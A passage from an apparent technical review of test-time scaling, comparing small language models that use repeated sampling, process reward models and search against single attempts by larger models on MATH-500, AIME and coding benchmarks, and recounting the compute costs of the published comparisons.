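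| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | PRM not named, 1.5B to 72B | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 512 | Method chosen for each generator | 72.2% against 71.4% |

Snell and colleagues describe the two Llama studies as independent reproductions of their main findings. Both studies found that the best search method depends on difficulty and that a small model can beat a single attempt by a larger model. However, Hugging Face did not match the computation of the two models, so its result does not reproduce the FLOPs-matched comparison. The rows with the largest differences in model size also have the loosest controls on computation or the least information about the verifier.

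### When the larger model gets the same help

A single attempt by the large model is a reasonable baseline if the small model's attempts together use no more computation than that. For the 3B and 405B Llama models, this is roughly true if only generation is counted. At equal length, 256 solutions by the 3B model take about as much computation as two by the 405B model. Running the PRM adds to this.

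When the models are closer in size, a single attempt by the larger one is a much weaker baseline. The computation needed to generate 256 solutions with a 7B model would produce about 25 with a 72B model, enough for a useful majority vote. Liu and colleagues compared generators on MATH-500, giving each the same kinds of help.

| Generator | One attempt | Majority vote | Best method with a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
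| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
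| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The 7B Qwen model with a PRM beat the 72B model's single attempt by 7.2 percentage points and its majority vote by 3.8 points. When the 72B model also used a PRM, the 7B model was 0.8 points behind, a difference of four problems.

The 7B model scored 91.0% with a 72B PRM and 88.0% with a 7B PRM. The lower score is still 4.2 points above the 72B generator's single attempt and about level with its majority vote. This is some of the best evidence for small systems in the study, because the 7B generator and 7B verifier together had only about 14 billion parameters.

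Across the Qwen family, the gap between the smallest and largest generators shrank from 52 points with one attempt to 15 with a PRM. Among the generators from 7B to 72B, it nearly disappeared, with all of them scoring about 91%. Higher scores were possible on this benchmark, since the reasoning-trained model DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% with a single attempt. The PRM may be limiting these Qwen generators, because a generator gets no credit for a correct solution that the verifier steers it away from or passes over. In that case, the similar scores with the same PRM show how far a strong verifier can make up for a weak generator, and also that a strong generator benefits less from a verifier that is no better than it is.

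The gap is wider for the Llama models. In Puri and colleagues' study, the 1B model with particle filtering beat the 8B model's single attempt by about 10 points, but trailed by 15 when both models used particle filtering. Liu and colleagues tested the 405B model without voting or a verifier, so their study does not show how much of the 3B model's lead would remain if the larger model had used either.

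MATH-500 is also the easier of the two benchmarks. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 4 problems with one attempt, 10 with the 7B PRM and 11 with the 72B PRM. The summary by generator size covers only MATH-500, so it does not show whether the gap between the 7B and 72B generators also closes on AIME.

### Comparisons with reasoning models in 2025

Comparisons from 2025 increasingly used OpenAI's reasoning models as baselines. OpenAI has not disclosed these models' sizes, so the results compare capability but not parameter counts.

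Small models with particle filtering scored below o1-preview on AIME 2024, the harder benchmark. Red Hat's *reasoning versus inference time scaling* (2025) reported that a 32B Qwen model with a 72B PRM then beat o1-preview by one question. That system had 104 billion parameters in total, so it was not a small model, and one question out of 30 is too little to establish a lead.

*rStar-Math* (2025) trained a small generator and a small PRM on solutions found by Monte Carlo tree search, and used the same kind of search to answer problems. The paper reports that small models can rival or surpass o1 in mathematics this way, without learning from a stronger model. The gain comes from extensive extra training as well as search, so the result does not show what a verifier adds to an unmodified small model.

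*Value-Guided Search* (2025) used a model that estimates how promising a partial solution is. With 64 generations and a weighted vote, its generator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 45.7% on competition problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, level with o3-mini at its medium setting. The generator had already been trained on solutions from the far larger DeepSeek-R1, an advantage the general-purpose Llama and Qwen generators lacked.

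o3-mini dates from January 2025. The larger models in the four main comparisons are older still: PaLM 2 and Llemma date from 2023, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o from 2024. The measured wins are therefore over models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and most are over a single attempt by those models.

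## Counting the full cost

A PRM has to read every solution it scores. A model with P parameters performs about 2P FLOPs for each token it writes, a rule that *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) applies. Reading a token takes about as many. If the generator has G parameters and the PRM has V, scoring every token once multiplies the total computation by (G + V)/G. Adding a 7B PRM to a 7B generator doubles the computation, and adding a 72B PRM to a 3B generator multiplies it by 25.

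In two of the main benchmark comparisons, the published compute figures are consistent with counting only the generator. The recounts below are calculated from those figures, assuming that the PRM processes each token once.

### The Llemma comparison recounted

Wu and colleagues list 1.0 × 10^15 FLOPs for 256 solutions by Llemma-7B. At 14 billion FLOPs per token, that is about 280 tokens per solution, which leaves no compute for the 34B PRM. Their appendix also suggests that the PRM was not counted, because it lists the same compute for majority voting as for the two selection rules that use PRM scores. Running the PRM once over the 256 solutions would add about 4.9 × 10^15 FLOPs, almost five times the compute used to generate them.

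| System | Published FLOPs | FLOPs with the PRM | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary sampling, 256 solutions | 10.0 × 10^14 | 58.6 × 10^14 | 45.5% |
| 34B, ordinary sampling, 64 solutions | 12.1 × 10^14 | 24.2 × 10^14 | 46.7% |
| 7B, REBASE, 32 solutions | 1.5 × 10^14 | 8.7 × 10^14 | 46.8% |
| 34B, REBASE, 8 solutions | 1.8 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 42.9% |
| 34B, REBASE, 32 solutions | 7.1 × 10^14 | 14.2 × 10^14 | 49.2% |

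The 7B model's 32 REBASE solutions used slightly less computation than the 34B model's 8 when the PRM is left out, but about 2.4 times as much when it is included. The 34B model could have produced about 20 solutions with that much computation. Interpolating between its scores at 8 and 32 solutions gives an estimated score of roughly 47%, level with the 7B model.

The results for ordinary sampling with a plain majority vote need no correction, because they involve no PRM. On MATH-500, the 7B model reached 41.0% with 32 solutions, about one point more than the 34B model, which reached 39.9% with 8 solutions and about a fifth more computation. On GSM8K, the 34B model scored higher, 84.3% to 80.0%.

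The same PRM also scored the solutions from the Pythia models, which Wu and colleagues used to derive their formula for the best model size. Generating a token with the 12B model takes 29 times as much compute as with the 410M model, but only 1.3 times as much if we include the compute a 34B PRM uses to read each token. The finding that the smallest models are best at small budgets therefore probably depends on leaving out the PRM's compute.

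### The Llama comparison recounted

Liu and colleagues give 3.07 × 10^17 FLOPs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 4.25 × 10^17 for the 405B model, without explaining how they counted. The numbers are far too large for one question but fit a run through all 500 MATH problems. In that case, the 3B figure implies about 400 tokens for each of the 256 solutions per problem, and the 405B figure implies about 1,050 tokens for its single answer. If the 405B model's answers had also averaged 400 tokens, its total would have been 1.6 × 10^17 FLOPs, and the small model would have used almost twice as many, even without counting the PRM's compute.

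Since the PRM behind the 3B model's headline score is unknown, the table covers three of the sizes in the study.

| PRM | FLOPs for the 3B system | Compared with the 405B model |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3.1 × 10^17 | 0.7 times |
| 1.5B | 4.6 × 10^17 | 1.1 times |
| 7B | 10.2 × 10^17 | 2.4 times |
| 72B | 76.8 × 10^17 | 18 times |

The small model is still more accurate on MATH-500, but the claim that it needed less computation at test time does not hold with any of these PRMs.

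Liu and colleagues also report that small models cut total computation, including pretraining, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For this pair the factor is 225, and almost all of it comes from pretraining, which took 3.65 × 10^25 FLOPs for the 405B model and 1.62 × 10^23 for the 3B model. A PRM has to be pretrained too. The paper's figure for a 7B Qwen model implies 18 trillion training tokens. If a 72B PRM started from a model trained on as many tokens, the factor would fall from 225 to about 5, and answering roughly two billion questions would use up the remaining saving.

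Two other results hold up better when the verifier's computation is counted. Snell and colleagues' comparison already accounts for a verifier the same size as the generator. In Liu and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 7B PRM scored about as high on MATH-500 as a majority vote by the 72B Qwen model. With the PRM included, generating and scoring 256 solutions takes as much computation as about 50 attempts by the 72B model, which is enough for such a vote. The two systems therefore remain about level.

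### Reading is faster than writing

FLOP counts exaggerate how much time a PRM takes. A generator writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to load data from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic. A verifier scores a solution that is already written, so it can process all the tokens at once. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe reward scoring as usually a single pass that is considerably less demanding than generation. They were writing about reinforcement learning, but the operation is the same. Companies rent chips by the hour, so shorter running time also saves money.

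The 3B Llama system with a 7B PRM would match the 405B model's published cost if a FLOP of reading cost about a sixth as much as a FLOP of writing. With a 72B PRM, a FLOP of reading would have to cost about a sixtieth as much. The first ratio seems possible on some hardware, the second much less so.

The saving is smaller when a PRM guides a search. The generator has to stop after each step and wait for scores, and Besta and colleagues warn that scoring intermediate steps can take several passes. If the PRM caches its computation for earlier steps, it still reads each token only once. If it rereads the whole solution so far after each of ten equal steps, it reads 5.5 times as many tokens.

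### Finding out which problems are hard

Studies that choose a search method by question difficulty also leave out the compute needed to estimate that difficulty. Snell and colleagues' approach used 16 solutions per question instead of 64, saving 48, but needed 2,048 samples to estimate the question's difficulty. A system would have to answer the same question about 43 times to save as many samples as the estimate used.

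Drawing fewer samples makes the estimate unreliable. At a success rate of 10%, which Liu and colleagues use as the border between hard and medium problems, a model fails all of its first eight attempts 43% of the time. The chance of failing all 32 of 32 attempts is only 3%, but that many attempts is twice the 16-solution budget. Measuring a success rate also requires the correct answer, so a deployed system would have to rely on verifier scores instead.

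Iyengar spreads the computation needed for planning over many questions. His planner, SPLIT, draws 32 samples from each generator on each of a set of problems with known answers, and measures how often the generators succeed and the verifier errs. It then applies one plan to new problems. On MATH this took 64 problems, or 2,048 samples for each generator, as many as Snell and colleagues drew for one question. However, the plan no longer adapts to each question.

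Stopping at the first accepted solution restores some of that adaptation without estimating difficulty, since easy problems tend to end early. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget and kept success at about the planned level. Giving the unused budget to problems still unsolved raised success by 0.56 percentage points on average. The gain was small partly because none of the models ever solved most of the problems.

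### Memory traffic

Two models can perform the same number of FLOPs but take very different amounts of time on the same chip. To generate each token, the chip loads the key-value cache, which stores data about every earlier token. The total amount loaded therefore grows with the square of the solution's length.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a cost formula around this in *Kinetics*. For one solution with a short prompt, it reduces to:

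cost = 2PL + (r + I) × D × L²

P is the number of parameters, L the number of tokens written, and D the size of the cache per token. The constant r depends on the model's attention design. I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to load one unit of data, and it is large on modern chips. The formula omits parameter loading because a busy server loads the parameters once for many requests.

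Small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, almost three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes. By parameter count alone, a 14B model uses as many resources to generate 8,000 tokens as a 4B model uses to generate 24,000. With the cache included, the 4B model can generate only about 9,000 tokens with the same resources.

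The new measure changes which model is most efficient. Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on AIME 2024. Measured in FLOPs, repeated sampling from small models was the most efficient way to reach high coverage. Under the new measure, it was better to move to a larger model first, up to about 14B, and only then draw more samples. For a family of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the size at which to start drawing more samples was 7B. Following this rule reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. They conclude that earlier work significantly overestimated small models.

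The experiments used an oracle to pick the correct answer, so they leave out the verifier's errors and the compute it uses. They also involved very long outputs. The ratio of the cache term to the parameter term grows in proportion to output length, so it is only an eightieth as large for a 400-token solution as for a 32,000-token one. The correction to the Llemma and Llama comparisons would therefore be much smaller than for models that reason at length.

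The result also depends on the hardware and the model's design. On a personal computer that serves one user, loading the parameters can account for most of the resources used, and the group acknowledges that smaller models may be more appropriate there. Sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only part of the cache, removes most of the squared term. The 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models again became the best choice over a wider range of budgets with sparse attention. A practical version raised the 0.6B model's throughput about 26-fold in a test.

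### Waiting time and prices

A user may care more about waiting time than total computation. A model can generate a hundred independent solutions in parallel, so with enough chips the wait is about as long as the slowest solution takes. Step-by-step search is harder to speed up this way because each round depends on the previous round's scores.

Prices introduce a different distortion. Iyengar models the cost of a sample as the number of parameters raised to a power γ, multiplied by the number of tokens. A γ of 1 corresponds to computation. He uses about 0.7 to imitate prices that rise more slowly than model size, and about 0.5 to imitate the waiting time when larger models run on more chips. Applied to the 3B and 405B Llama models with answers of equal length and no PRM, these values give:

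| γ | 3B solutions for the cost of one 405B answer | 405B answers for the cost of 256 3B solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 22 |
| 0 (same price per token) | 1 | 256 |

Sampling from a small model looks best when costs follow computation and worse as prices vary less with model size. The exponents are modelling choices, and actual prices can differ a great deal, as with the 35-fold gap between Gemini Pro and Flash.

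On CodeContests, with the public tests as the verifier, always using the strongest model was the best rule when γ was 0.5 or lower and lost 0.9 percentage points at higher γ. Using the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost was best only when all tokens had the same price, and lost 3.3 to 4.7 points under all other pricing.

### Solving or checking

With a verifier that writes out its reasoning, checking can easily cost more than solving. Singhi and colleagues studied how to divide a budget when one model does both. If a system writes S solutions, checks each V times, and each check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is:

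C = S × (1 + λV)

The group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on critiques written by GPT-4o and allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. With 32 checks per solution, generating and checking one candidate takes as much computation as generating 65 solutions. The verifier matches a majority vote with a quarter as many solutions, but at equal computation the majority vote performs better until the budget is large.

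| Model and benchmark | Extra computation to match the best majority vote | Largest gain reported |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, with 128 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, with 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, with 64 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Almost double, with 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, with 16 times |

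Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions on MATH, so checking was worth more beyond that budget. Checking helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. The fine-tuned verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that the same model needed without fine-tuning. All these verifiers judged whole solutions, so the exact multiples may not apply to a PRM that writes an analysis of each step.

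For budgets large enough to justify checking, Singhi and colleagues fitted the best division with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

A budget 100 times larger should therefore buy about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks of each.

Iyengar tested an adaptation of this rule and several simpler rules in October 2026. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best plan in hindsight, averaged over budgets. The MATH column uses a simulated verifier, and the CodeContests column uses real tests. The last two columns use language models as judges, and each judgement uses as much of the budget as a solution.

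| Rule | MATH | CodeContests | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Highest accuracy per unit of cost | 19.81 | 3.74 | – | – |
| One judgement per solution | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judgements per solution | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The 12-point losses on MATH come mostly from budgets too small for a single attempt by the 70B model. Both rules chose that model anyway, so they submitted nothing. With a budget large enough for four 8B solutions, SPLIT drew three and solved 36% of the problems. A sensible user would do the same without a planner, so the averages overstate how badly these rules would perform in practice. Iyengar also points out that the exponents were meant for dividing one model's budget between solving and checking,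 not for choosing a model. On MATH-500, where they were used that way, they performed as well as SPLIT.

The two judge columns are more informative. On MATH-500, the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, so it was best to use almost the whole budget for new solutions. On GPQA, using only one judgement lowered the score by 2.6 points. The best split between new solutions and repeated checks depends on how often the checks repeat the same mistake, which has to be measured. Treating errors as independent made the losses of Iyengar's planner 1.2 to 4.8 times as large.

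The number of attempts also matters. For a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, the best version of SPLIT accepted any patch when there was only one attempt, used a lenient threshold with two attempts, and used a stricter one with four or more. It fell 0.33 points short of the best choices in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short.

### A score or a written analysis

Scoring a candidate with a conventional PRM the same size as the generator takes at most as much compute as generating one more solution. A written check twice as long as the solution takes as much as generating two, and averaging several checks multiplies that. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that this makes verifiers that only output a score the better choice under realistic budgets. These verifiers could do worse than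 written ones when they chose the answer alone, but combined with a majority vote, they beat written verification at the same compute budget, by up to 15.3% on AIME 2025.

This agrees with Singhi and colleagues, who found that written checks become worthwhile only at larger compute budgets, and with Zhao and colleagues, who found that GenPRM beat a majority vote only when the token budget was large.

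A scoring verifier adds little computation only if it is small relative to the generator. A 1.5B PRM adds about 21% to the computation of a 7B generator. A 72B PRM reading a 3B model's solution performs as many FLOPs as a 3B verifier that writes 12 checks, each twice as long as the solution. Replacing the large PRM with a smaller one that writes its reasoning could therefore save computation, although the large one would still have the advantage of processing the solution's tokens in parallel.

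### Training a model to be sampled many times

The comparisons so far treat the models as fixed, but a developer who knows that a system will sample repeatedly can also train a different model. The Chinchilla rule, the usual guide to pretraining, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, but it accounts only for training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, April 2026) adds the compute used for sampling.

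The researchers set one compute limit for training, which takes 6 × N × D FLOPs for N parameters and D tokens, and another for sampling, which takes 2 × N × k FLOPs per token for k samples. Halving the model's size allows twice as much training data and twice as many samples. They fitted two formulas for pass@k to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. One predicts a loss based on pass@k and the other predicts pass@k itself. Under both formulas, the predicted best model is far smaller and trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

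To test the forecasts, the group trained 21 such models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the best of them had 37M parameters and reached a pass@k of 49.9%. The best model trained in the usual way had 455M parameters and reached 27.3%. Both used the same training budget, which gave the small model about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and the larger one 21. The sampling budget allowed the small model about 27 attempts and the larger one about two. The smaller, longer-trained models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, though on some of them both scores were below 2%. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning on three tasks, but the best models then had a somewhat less extreme ratio of training tokens to parameters.

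Developers already train small models on many more tokens per parameter than large ones, to save compute at inference. Liu and colleagues' pretraining figures work out to about 3,000 tokens per parameter for the 3B Llama model and 37 for the 405B one. Part of the small model's strength under repeated sampling may come from this difference in training.

Roberts and colleagues tested only models below 1B parameters on simple tasks, and pass@k assumes an oracle that identifies correct answers. A real verifier would add its own compute. If a 901M-parameter verifier had to read every token, the sampling budget that gave the 37M model 27 attempts would cover only one. Shrinking the generator further would save almost no compute, because the verifier would use most of it.

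## Reasoning-trained models and tasks outside mathematics

Most of the small generators in the comparisons so far were ordinary instruction-tuned models, which typically write a few hundred tokens. Reasoning-trained models write thousands and often correct their own mistakes. Small models usually acquire this ability by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek, for example, trained several small Qwen models on solutions from its 671B-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

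### Search with a distilled generator

Liu and colleagues applied their search methods to two of these distilled models. The table compares the two with an ordinary Qwen model and with larger reasoning models that answered once.

| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one attempt | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 72B PRM | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one attempt | 92.4% | 63.3% |
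| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a PRM | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a PRM | 91.6% | 63.3% |
| o1-mini, one attempt | 90.0% | 63.6% |
| o1, one attempt | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one attempt | 97.3% | 79.8% |

On AIME, distillation helped the 7B model far more than a 72B process reward model (PRM) did. The distilled model solved 19 of the 30 problems without a verifier, while the ordinary model solved 11 with the PRM. On the easier MATH-500, the two scored nearly the same.

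The gains add up, since the distilled model solved 25 AIME problems with a PRM. That is about one more than o1 or DeepSeek-R1 solved, which is too small a lead to show that the 7B system is better. According to the paper's introduction, the 7B model also surpasses DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but R1 scores 2.1 points higher in the paper's results.

Other kinds of reasoning training produced smaller gains. Liu and colleagues list five 7B models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning or on solutions found by tree search. With one attempt, these scored between 23.3% and 33.3% on AIME, and none beat the ordinary Qwen model with a 7B PRM, which scored 33.3%. The comparison favours the Qwen system because the other five models had no verifier.

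The paper reports that the distilled 7B model used a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's computation at test time, 8.15 × 10^17 FLOPs against 4.03 × 10^18. The figure for R1 appears to count all 671 billion of its parameters, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion for each token. If only those are counted, R1 used about 2.2 × 10^17 FLOPs, and the small model used nearly four times as much.

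Liu and colleagues report no majority-vote score for the distilled models, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the PRM. A PRM would probably struggle with these models' output.

### Why long reasoning is hard to score step by step

A model like DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of thinking before a short, orderly final response. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thinking branches, returns to earlier steps and drops assumptions, and how its steps are more loosely connected than those in the final response.

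Suppose a reasoning model working on the kennel problem multiplies the two Bulldogs by seven days and gets 14, leaving out the 3 kilograms each one eats per day. It then corrects the figure to 42 and reaches the right total of 147. A PRM would be right to give the mistaken step a low score, such as 0.1. But if the system scores a solution by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores, the whole solution gets at most 0.1. A step-by-step search might discard the attempt before the model corrects the mistake.

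Long attempts also cause problems when step scores are multiplied. A system that starts a new step at every line break can divide one attempt into hundreds of steps, and the product of 200 scores of 0.99 is only 0.13.

The usual training labels do not prepare a PRM to judge reasoning that continues after a mistake. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on each solution only up to the first wrong step, so the training data contained no examples of sound reasoning after a mistake. If the labels instead come from a reasoning model's rollouts, nearly every step counts as correct.

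Zou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini reasoning model wrote for 1,000 problems. The two models' scores largely overlapped when the PRM scored their thinking, but separated more clearly when it scored only their final responses.

In a second test, each PRM selected 1,000 solutions from a pool of 59,000, and the group fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on each selection. The model solved 77.0% of MATH-500 when the 72B PRM had scored the thinking and 77.8% when it had scored the final responses. Random selection gave 68.4%, and selection by the Math-Shepherd PRM gave 67.8%. The 72B PRM's scores therefore still carry useful information about long reasoning, while the older PRM's carry almost none. The test is indirect, though, because the solutions that make good training data are not always the ones most likely to be correct.

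The group's own PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM, learns from three scores for each step of the thinking: its similarity to the final response, a judge model's rating of its logic, and how well it follows from the step before. A weighted average combines them, with the most weight on the highest score. A step that gets 0.8 for similarity, 0.2 for logic and 0.5 for continuity scores 0.56 overall, above the plain average of 0.5. A step can therefore get a fair score by resembling the final response even when the judge model rates its logic poorly, which is a weakness if the final response is wrong. Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 6.3% from using the PRM at test time.

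*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) introduces a reward model that reads only the thinking and gives it a single overall score. The model reached 88.6% accuracy on its validation data. This figure measures how well it learned its labels, not how many problems it helps a generator solve.

### What a verifier adds beyond a majority vote

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, without dividing solutions into steps. They cut distilled models' solutions at random points and had the 1.5B distilled model finish each one. They then trained a 1.5B verifier on 2.5 million of these completions to predict whether a partial solution would end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer before the length limit.

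The generator writes blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the verifier compares them only when they are complete. The generator writes two candidate continuations for each surviving solution, and the search ends with a weighted vote. In tests on AIME 2024 with block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens, blocks shorter than 4,096 lowered accuracy. A long block lets the model make a mistake and correct it before the verifier evaluates the result.

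The table shows average accuracy on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The generator was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a budget of 256 solutions except in the first row.

| Verifier | Vote over finished solutions | Search, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 19.4% | – |
| None, majority vote | 39.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |
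| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| The group's 1.5B verifier | 43.2% | 45.7% |

Majority voting alone doubled the model's accuracy. The two existing PRMs, each nearly five times the generator's size, improved on majority voting by at most 1.9 points, with margins of error of about a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the distilled model's long solutions differed too much from the PRMs' training data. Their own verifier added 6 points, so a verifier can still help a small reasoning model if the verifier was trained on this kind of reasoning.

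Some of the gain may come from search steering the model towards solutions that finish within the length limit. Up to half of the 1.5B model's ordinary attempts hit that limit. With search, the average solution shrank from 12,793 tokens to 11,219.

The verifier's advantage over majority voting was smaller with the 14B model than with the 7B distilled model. With the 7B model and 128 solutions, search scored 56.4% and voting 50.5%. With the 14B model and 64 solutions, search scored 61.0% and voting 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 search scored more than 7 points below voting. The verifier was trained on completions by the 1.5B model, so this is another case of a verifier judging a generator it was not trained on.

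Those scores put the small systems level with some much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 60.8% with one attempt, against 61.0% for the 14B generator with its 1.5B verifier. But the 14B model came within about a point of R1 by majority voting alone, so distillation and voting explain nearly all of this result. If solutions are equally long, 64 attempts by a 14B model take about 24 times as much computation as one by R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token.

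Wang and colleagues estimate that the verifier uses far less than 1% of the computation because it gives a score only at the end of each block. But it still has to read every block, so a verifier as large as the generator doubles the total computation.

The score that small systems must match rose quickly between OpenAI's releases. The 1.5B generator beat a single attempt by o3-mini by 4.7 points, using 256 solutions according to the paper's results table, although the abstract gives the number as 64. The newer o4-mini scored 69.8% with one attempt, almost 9 points more than the 14B generator with search. These comparisons include no models released after the first half of 2025, so they do not show how small systems compare with the much stronger models of late 2026.

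Larger reasoning models gain even less from an existing PRM. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, drew 64 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 and had the 72B Qwen PRM choose one. For both models, the PRM was exactly as accurate as a majority vote on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a Chinese olympiad. On AIME 2025, at least one of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions was correct for 28 of the 30 problems, but the PRM and the vote each got only 23 right.

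The group then had each model judge its own solutions. With 64 solutions per problem, this method solved one or two more AIME problems than a majority vote in three of the four comparisons and the same number in the other. The models judged their solutions to the hardest problems poorly. On one olympiad problem, QwQ-32B produced 3 correct solutions out of 64 and accepted 55 of the 64, including 2 of the correct ones. DeepSeek-R1 produced 19 correct solutions to the same problem and accepted 39 solutions, of which 10 were correct.

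R1's precision in judging its own solutions to this problem was higher than QwQ's, 25.6% against 3.6%, only because more of its solutions were correct. Picking at random would have given a correct solution 29.7% of the time for R1 and 4.7% for QwQ, so both models did slightly worse than chance. Feng and colleagues take R1's higher precision as a sign that stronger solvers judge themselves more reliably, but the figures for this problem do not support that.

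Self-judgement also looks less promising for small models. When the group prompted reasoning models to find errors on ProcessBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and its 32B distilled version 76.7, but the 7B version scored only 53.0. A conventional 7B PRM scores 73.5, so a small generator probably still needs a separately trained verifier.

### Proofs and programs

Outside word problems, the value of repeated sampling depends heavily on the verifier available for the task. Formal proof has the best one, because a proof checker accepts practically no invalid proofs. The 8B Llama model had higher coverage than the 70B model on formal proofs, so it also produced usable proofs for more problems.

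A PRM has a smaller role in a system that uses a formal checker to verify proofs. It affects how many attempts the search needs, since it can steer towards promising partial proofs or discard good ones, but it cannot cause the system to submit an invalid proof. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the intended question, which the checker cannot detect.

Code can be checked with tests, but some wrong programs pass them. A learned verifier can judge programs when good tests are missing, and it may not need training on code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and another on solutions to programming problems. Each PRM then picked one of eight programs written by a Qwen coding model. The table shows the share of problems solved on four benchmarks. The share was lower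 on LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench than on HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Generator and selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one attempt | 81.1% | 72.2% | 14.2% | 49.0% |
| 7B, majority vote | 81.5% | 73.7% | 15.6% | 50.7% |
| 7B, code PRM | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |
| 7B, mathematics PRM | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| 32B, one attempt | 82.9% | 77.0% | 25.8% | 57.5% |
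| 32B, mathematics PRM | 91.5% | 78.8% | 30.3% | 60.1% |

The PRM trained on mathematics outperformed the one trained on code on three of the four benchmarks. The difference on HumanEval+ is only about three problems, so Chen and colleagues reasonably call the two comparable. Both PRMs started from general Qwen2.5 models, which had presumably been trained on a lot of code already, and the PRM training may mainly have taught them to express a judgement about each step. If so, the skill might not carry over to a subject on which the underlying model is weak.

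Majority voting added less than 2 points to the 7B model's score on every benchmark. Voting works poorly for code because two correct programs rarely look the same, so a verifier can contribute more there than in mathematics.

With the mathematics PRM, the 7B model beat a single attempt by the 32B model on HumanEval+ and, narrowly, on MBPP+, but it fell more than 3 points short on the two harder benchmarks. When the 32B model also had the PRM, it led on all four benchmarks by 1.5 to 7.7 points. The pattern resembles the one in mathematics.

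### Software agents

Brown et al. showed on SWE-bench Lite that repeated sampling substantially raises coverage for software agents, but the system still has to pick one patch for each issue.

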